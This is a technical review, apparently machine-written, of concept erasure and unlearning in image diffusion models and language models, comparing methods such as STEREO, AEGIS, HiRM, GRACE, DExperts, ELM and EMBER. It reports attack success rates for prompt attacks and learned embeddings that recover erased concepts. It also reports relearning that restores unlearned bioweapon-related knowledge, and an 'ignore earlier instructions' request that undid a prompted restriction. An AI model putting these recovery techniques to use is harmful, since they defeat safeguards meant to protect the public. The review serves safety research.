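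Laboratories also disagree about how much damage STEREO does. After erasing nudity, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* measured the distance between each edited model's pictures and the original model's for ordinary captions. The distance was 139.5 for STEREO and 13.9 for ESD. Li and colleagues got nearly equal Fréchet Inception Distances for the two methods, 18.3 and 18.2. They were presumably comparing with real photographs, because their unedited model scores 16.7 and would score zero against its own pictures. An edited model can produce plausible photographs that look very different from the original's. *SuMa* (2025) supports the less favourable result, finding that STEREO blocks learned embeddings but reduces image quality.

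### Does gradient ascent remove the concept or damage the generator?

Gradient ascent has to stop early because longer training damages the whole model. For English springers and garbage trucks, Lu and colleagues stopped after only ten steps. If the method were gradually removing stored knowledge about churches, more training should eventually remove all of it and then have no further effect.

General damage can't explain the whole result, though. Gradient ascent left the model with about 67% of its ability on other concepts (52.2/78.0). If it had damaged everything equally, the model would also have kept about 67% of its ability on the erased objects, and a good recovery test should have found them in roughly half of the pictures. The test with learned embeddings found them in 0.6%, so the damage must be concentrated on the erased concept and perhaps its neighbours.

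Concentrated damage is not the same as removal. As with VisualErase, a network that treats churches differently from parachutes must still respond to whatever distinguishes them. Retraining the model alongside a control that never learned churches would help show whether churches were removed, but Lu and colleagues ran no retraining test. In the tiny networks of Kodama and colleagues, the weights behind a "forgotten" clause had hardly changed.

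Scissorhands, which resets the connections most sensitive to the concept and then retrains them, is a clearer case of damage. When Li and colleagues used it to remove churches, two of their three prompt attacks succeeded only 6% and 0% of the time. But the Fréchet Inception Distance for ordinary captions, where higher is worse, rose from 16.7 to 68.0, and a generator that draws most things badly will pass many tests of whether churches were removed. Their own method, AEGIS, matched the 6% result with a distance of only 19.1, so that much resistance is possible with far less damage to other images.

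### Do newer methods escape the trade-off?

AEGIS changes what ESD pushes away from. Li and colleagues argue that a single word can lie far from the centre of its family of meanings, which would explain why erasing "nudity" with ESD hardly affected "erotic". AEGIS searches for an embedding c′ closer to that centre and uses the target

ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c′) − ε(x)].

It trains the model towards this target on adversarial prompts, and updates c′ as the model changes.

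To protect other concepts, AEGIS constrains changes to the weights, which requires no extra prompts or images. When an erasure step would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS cancels part of the movement in that direction. At full strength, it cancels all of it, so the weights can only move perpendicular to that direction. The table compares the success rates of three prompt attacks.

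| Concept and method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| Nudity, STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Nudity, AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Church, ESD | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Church, STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% |
| Church, AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% |

AEGIS also preserved image quality slightly better than STEREO in both cases. It resists prompts well, but its edits may be easier to undo because it protects other concepts by limiting how far the weights move. In tests by Siddiqui and colleagues, moving the weights further made relearning harder.

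Push-pull anchoring trains the key and value matrices with two limits. Let sim stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The "push" penalises the new output for "church" if its similarity to the old one is above a threshold. The "pull" penalises it if

sim(new church, old building) / sim(old church, old building)

falls below 0.40. If the two old outputs had a similarity of 0.6, the new output for "church" would need a similarity of at least 0.24 to "building". Neither limit asks for more change once it is met, which helps to keep the side effects small. After the erasure of nudity, the distance from the original model's pictures was 1.4, against STEREO's 139.5.

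The method is much less robust than STEREO. Learned embeddings recovered nudity in 20% of cases, compared with 4% for STEREO, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 83%, compared with 8%. The paper acknowledges that the method has no explicit defence against attacks and suggests adding STEREO's search stage. It is unclear whether the side effects would stay low with that addition.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, report what looks like the best balance. Their method, HiRM, trains only the first block of the text encoder, where earlier research had located visual attributes. It sets the loss at the last block, where the encoder has assembled the meaning of the prompt:

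average over tokens of ‖h − k · r‖²,

where h is the last block's output for a token, r is the replacement and k sets its strength. In the version called HiRM-R, r is a random direction. In HiRM-S, it is the output for another concept, such as "an image in photo style" for a painter.

On the concepts used by Lu and colleagues, HiRM-S completed only 9.4% of the objects when the original model had run the first five steps, and adding noise recovered 7.0%. Accuracy on other concepts was 81.1%, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model, but removing one concept, such as churches, is unlikely to improve images of another, such as golf balls. Lee and colleagues copied the competing methods' figures from the earlier study, so part of HiRM's advantage may come from differences between the two set-ups.

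STEREO also looked safe after five steps but not after ten, and Lee and colleagues don't report the longer test.

HiRM is a useful extra barrier but not a means of removal, because it leaves the image network's weights unchanged. Anyone with the files can restore the original text encoder and generate churches again. This matters less for services whose operators control the model, which is the use Lee and colleagues intend. They also show that the edited encoder transfers to FLUX without further training, and that adding it to an ESD edit of FLUX reduced the success of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 41.1% to 12.6%.

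Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come close to building the module imagined in the first section, which detects churches in a half-finished picture and steers away from them. They run prompts about the concept through the frozen network and record the main directions in which its internal features vary. They then train small add-on layers, called adapters, to change the features mostly along those directions. During sampling, a gate measures how much of the current features lies in the recorded directions:

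gate = sigmoid(40 · (E − τ)), with τ = √(K/C) + 0.03.

E is the length of the part of the feature vector along those directions, divided by the vector's full length. K is the number of directions, and C is the number of channels in the layer. When K = 16 and C = 1,024, τ is 0.155. The gate is then 98% open at E = 0.255 and 2% open at E = 0.055, so the adapters mostly leave unrelated pictures unchanged.

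GRACE reduced nudity under Ring-A-Bell prompts from 89.5% to 0.0%, but a search over embeddings still recovered it in 41.5% of cases. The five competing methods did worse under that search, at 47% to 70%. GRACE keeps the original network frozen, so deleting its adapters restores that network completely. Push-pull anchoring's experiments exclude detachable modules for this reason.

The next table shows which recovery tests appear in the main experiments for each method.

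| Method | Learned embedding | Searched prompt | Half-finished image | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | no | yes | no | no |
| Push-pull anchoring | yes | yes | no | no |
| HiRM | no | nudity only | five steps only | yes |
| GRACE | yes | yes | no | no |

None of them includes inpainting, text-free inversion or retraining on the erased concept. The trade-off has eased for the attacks that researchers chose to measure. Two of the four methods leave the image network unchanged. The other two, AEGIS and push-pull anchoring, alter it, but without a retraining test nobody can tell how much of the concept they removed from it.

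### What if the model never trained on the concept?

The most direct way to keep a concept out of the weights is to keep it out of the training data. Filtering the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 only about halved the number of test images with exposed body parts (see the first section). In the RECE paper, Gong and colleagues repeated the test with version 2.1, whose makers also filtered the data. Their count includes feet, bellies and armpits, which few people would call explicit, so the last column leaves those three out.

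| Model | All exposed parts | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 646 | 304 |
| Version 2.1, filtered data | 485 | 191 |
| Version 1.4 with ESD-u | 121 | 33 |
| Version 1.4 with RECE | 66 | 18 |

Even in the stricter count, filtering is associated with a reduction of only 37%, compared with 89% for ESD-u and 94% for RECE. Under attack, the filtered model does little better than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues found that P4D made the unedited version 2.1 produce nudity in 96% of cases, and UnlearnDiffAtk did so in 97%.

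One likely reason is that filters miss pictures. Another is that a model can combine things it has seen separately. Suppose a training set contains red circles, red triangles and blue circles, but no blue triangles. A model that reproduced its data perfectly would never draw a blue triangle. A network that has learned colour and shape separately can take "blue" from the circles and "triangle" from the red pictures, and add the two brackets:

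ε(x) + s · [ε(x, blue) − ε(x)] + s · [ε(x, triangle) − ε(x)].

Bradley and colleagues trained a model only on scenes with one object, and it could draw several objects this way, but only with a suitable choice of background. A filtered model may therefore still have learned most of the parts of a nude or a church, though probably not those of a particular person's face.

This complicates the use of attacks as a test of removal. Version 2.1 is an imperfect control, because some nude pictures probably got through its filter. Still, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 97% of the time against it, even though it was trained on far fewer of them, and applying AEGIS to the same model lowered that rate to 27%. If a model that had never seen a nude could also assemble one under attack, the lower rate would suggest active steering, because missing knowledge alone would not produce it.

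## Does the answer hold for language models?

Negative guidance is easy to apply to language models because they generate text token by token, just as autoregressive image models generate pictures. The method subtracts the next-token scores of a second model that favours the unwanted content from those of the original model.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on toxic internet comments (the anti-expert) and another on harmless comments (the expert). If z stands for the original model's scores, the new scores are

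z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻),

where z⁺ comes from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. They also tried leaving out the expert and using the original model in its place, which gives

(1 + α) · z − α · z⁻.

In terms of probabilities, this is P^(1+α) / P⁻^α, which is ratio negation for a single token.

Suppose a text begins "The wedding took place in a" and only three words can follow. The anti-expert is a model trained on texts about churches, and α is 2, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity.

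| Next word | Original model | Anti-expert | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| hotel | 30% | 15% | 26% |
| garden | 20% | 5% | 70% |

"Church" nearly disappears, but "garden" also overtakes "hotel", which the original model preferred. As with images, division favours whatever least resembles the concept.

Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 19.1% with the anti-expert alone, and to 12.8% with the expert as well. The anti-expert alone also made the text much less fluent. The text's perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 25 to 52, but only to 32 with both. So negation again works better when paired with a second concept that the output should show.

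### What changes when the output is text

As with image tokens, a finite vocabulary guarantees that the ratio is a valid distribution, but that distribution can still favor words that make no sense. Suppose the example also included the word "xylophone", with a probability of one in 100,000 in the original model and one in a billion in the anti-expert. Its weight would be 1,000, against 4.6 for the three sensible words together, so the steered model would produce "xylophone" 99.5% of the time. *DExperts* avoids this by steering only within the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the original model's probability, after discarding the less likely ones.

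Another problem is that steering each word differs from conditioning the whole text. Suppose a model writes "old" or "new" with equal probability, and then "church" or "hotel". After "old" it writes "church" 90% of the time, and after "new" only 10%. If we discard every text containing "church", 90% of the remaining texts are "new hotel". A sampler that only blocks the word "church" writes "old hotel" half the time, because the block doesn't change how often it writes "old".

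An anti-expert does better than this because it also favours "old", so steering away from it makes that word less likely from the start. But the sampler still rescales the probabilities to 100% after every word, while the formula for whole texts rescales once, over all possible texts. The two agree if the total before rescaling doesn't depend on the earlier words, but in general it does depend on them. Diffusion models have a similar mismatch when a sampler combines scores at each noise level.

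### Training the subtraction into the weights

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, did for text what ESD did for images, and name ESD as their inspiration. Their method is called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). It uses two descriptions of an author: c⁻ is an expert in the unwanted subject, such as bioweapons, and c⁺ is a novice. The target for a whole text X is

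P(X) · [P(c⁺|X) / P(c⁻|X)]^η.

By Bayes' rule, P(c|X) = P(X|c) · P(c) / P(X). In the ratio P(X) cancels, and P(c⁺)/P(c⁻) is the same for every text, so the target is proportional to

P(X) · [P(X|c⁺) / P(X|c⁻)]^η.

ELM applies the same formula to each next word. In terms of scores, the trained model should match

z + η · [z(c⁺) − z(c⁻)],

which is the *DExperts* formula with two prompts to one frozen model in place of two fine-tuned models. ESD's target is ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]. If a blank prompt replaces the novice, ELM's target becomes z − η · [z(c⁻) − z], and the two have the same form.

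Steering one word at a time, rather than whole texts, gives a passage no extra weight for the expert-like words it already contains. Those words may make the expert much more likely than the novice, but that factor is the same for every candidate next word, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

ELM follows its derivation more closely than ESD does in one respect. ESD's loss changes only the prediction for the concept's prompt, while ELM trains the model's predictions on 5,000 short passages about biosecurity, without including either description. A second loss trains the model to keep its old predictions on other texts.

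Gandikota and colleagues settled on a surprisingly high strength, η = 500. At that setting, a word that the novice is 1% more likely to use than the expert has its weight multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Taken literally, the target puts nearly all the probability on the word with the highest ratio of novice probability to expert probability, even if neither would be likely to write it. This may be why Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced gibberish about the erased subject until the researchers added a loss for fluency, although two larger models didn't need one.

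The fluency training also teaches smaller models to give a stock reply, in which they acknowledge that the subject is harmful and suggest a more cheerful one. As with VisualErase, the model has to recognise the subject to avoid it.

Still, the test results are good. On WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal features also did little better than chance at finding the answers. Fine-tuning on the erased material then raised accuracy to 42.2%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the knowledge had survived or was learned again, because the fine-tuning texts cover the same subject as the questions.

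Training the steering into the weights protects it from a user who simply asks the model to drop it. *DUET* (2026) compares an instruction to avoid Harry Potter, placed before each question, with a model trained to behave as if the instruction were there. The original model scored about 40 on questions about the books. The instruction reduced this to 4.5, but telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.6. The same request raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

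### Do the facts stay in the weights?

Text allows a cleaner relearning test than images do, because many facts are independent of each other. Learning when a treaty was signed does not help anyone guess when a bridge opened. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, the model can't have learned those answers from the retraining.

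They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B:

- gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text,
- training on wrong answers, and
- RMU, which pushes the model's internal features for the unwanted text towards a random direction.

For facts the model learned in its original training, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also produces some correct answers. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which recovers about 83% of the original model's above-chance accuracy.

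Deeb and Roger also ran a control with random birthdays that the model had never seen. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to at most 31.2%. When they instead taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts added late seem easier to remove, so tests that use them may overstate how well unlearning works.

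Their definition of removal is more precise than any available for churches. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning the year should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. We can use this definition without having to decide what a model that "never learned" the subject would look like. But it works only for facts that nobody could guess, so it doesn't apply to churches, because a church is not one of several arbitrary answers.

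Unrelated training can also undo unlearning, as it did with erased celebrities. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) took models that had unlearned biology and fine-tuned them on ordinary web text. In most cases, 100 steps fully restored their performance.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, trace part of the recovery to the token embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input. Most methods leave these alone and edit deeper layers. Their addition, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share, finds the directions related to the concept, and subtracts them:

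new embedding = old embedding − δ · (sum of the concept's parts).

For Harry Potter, the tokens might include "Hogwarts" and "Harry". After one such edit, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character of *Harry Potter* with a request for context.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 18 concepts. The unedited model scored 84.4%. CRISP is an earlier method that suppresses features related to the concept. The last row combines EMBER with the researchers' own edit to the deeper layers.

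| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| EMBER with own edit | 29.1% | 35% |

EMBER reduced existing methods' accuracy after relearning by up to 33%, and the researchers' own combination had half of RMU's accuracy after relearning. Random noise of the same size, added to the same embeddings, erased the concepts far less effectively, so the direction of the edit matters.

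It is less clear that the embeddings held the missing knowledge. They may work more like an address that deeper layers use to look up facts, so a model with damaged embeddings could relearn slowly even if the facts are still there. Consistent with this worry, Suslik and colleagues mention that an attacker could undo the edit in models that use the same embeddings at the input and the output. EMBER edits only the input copy, so the attacker could replace it with the intact output copy.

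### Same answers, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment I would most like to see done for images. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

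They then trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved almost identically before this training, so the difference must lie in the weights. The same happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

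This is the best evidence in the report so far that matching the right output distribution is not enough. Nobody claims that the distributions ESD and ELM aim for are those of a model never taught the concept, but a better target wouldn't have solved the problem. Starting from fresh weights did help. Lee and colleagues also found a version that takes less compute, which partly scrambles an unlearned model's weights and then trains it to recover its earlier outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

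Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leaks of forgotten answers, but became less effective after one pass of fine-tuning on those answers. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that methods with similar forgetting scores can change the inside of the model in very different ways.

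*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) has the most encouraging result. Its method changes how training updates whole weight matrices, and the paper includes a control trained only on the material to be kept. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten material and measured how easily a short opening led it to reproduce the rest of an answer. One version stayed close to the control throughout. So forgotten material is not always recoverable, at least with this amount of retraining. I would want to see the same result for knowledge from a model's original training before drawing a broader conclusion, given what happened with the birthdays.

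### Leaving the facts out of the training data

Filtering training data works much better for language models than it did for nudity in Stable Diffusion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected after training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge.

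Language models probably differ from image models here because the knowledge involved is different. An image model can assemble a nude from parts it learned elsewhere, but a language model can't use general biology to infer which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt, however. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it without difficulty. Models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal processing of unwanted text, often failed to answer even with the passage. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

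In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed one 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the figure only to 0.15 million.

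The extra delay behind the twentyfold gain probably comes from resistance to new training, as with meta-unlearning. The gain can't mean that the suppressed model contains twenty times less medical knowledge, because the filtered model is already close to one that never learned the subject. And 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two are measured to different endpoints. Predicting medical prose depends a lot on ordinary English and general biology, which the filtered model has, while the questions in *Deep Ignorance* depend on particular facts.

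### Drawing a church and answering a question

Some image tests have close counterparts in text. Giving an image model a half-finished picture is like giving a language model a half-finished passage, which anyone can type. Some language models are also diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that an earlier unlearning method for these models became much less stable with coarser sampling. Similarly, changing the sampler brought back erased objects in image models.

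The parallel fails mainly because drawing and answering test different knowledge. To draw a church, a model has to produce thousands of details that fit together, but none of them has to be true of any real church. A multiple-choice question needs one specific fact, which the model only has to recognise. On Llama, CRISP cut accuracy to 4.8% when the model had to write the answer itself, but only to 36.9% when it could choose from four options. Guessing explains much of that gap, but not all of it. The question format can also change which method does better. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did better than filtering when the model saw all the options together, but worse when it had to judge each answer separately.

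An edit to a model that handles both pictures and text can remove what the model knows about a person from pictures and leave what it knows from text. In an example from *MMUnlearner* (2025), an edited model given a photograph of an architect called her a marine biologist, but it still gave the right year of birth when asked about her by name. The edit was meant to remove only what the model could tell from her picture. *Single Image Unlearning* (2024) describes an unwanted result, in which a model trained to forget someone avoided the name but still answered a factual question about the person correctly.
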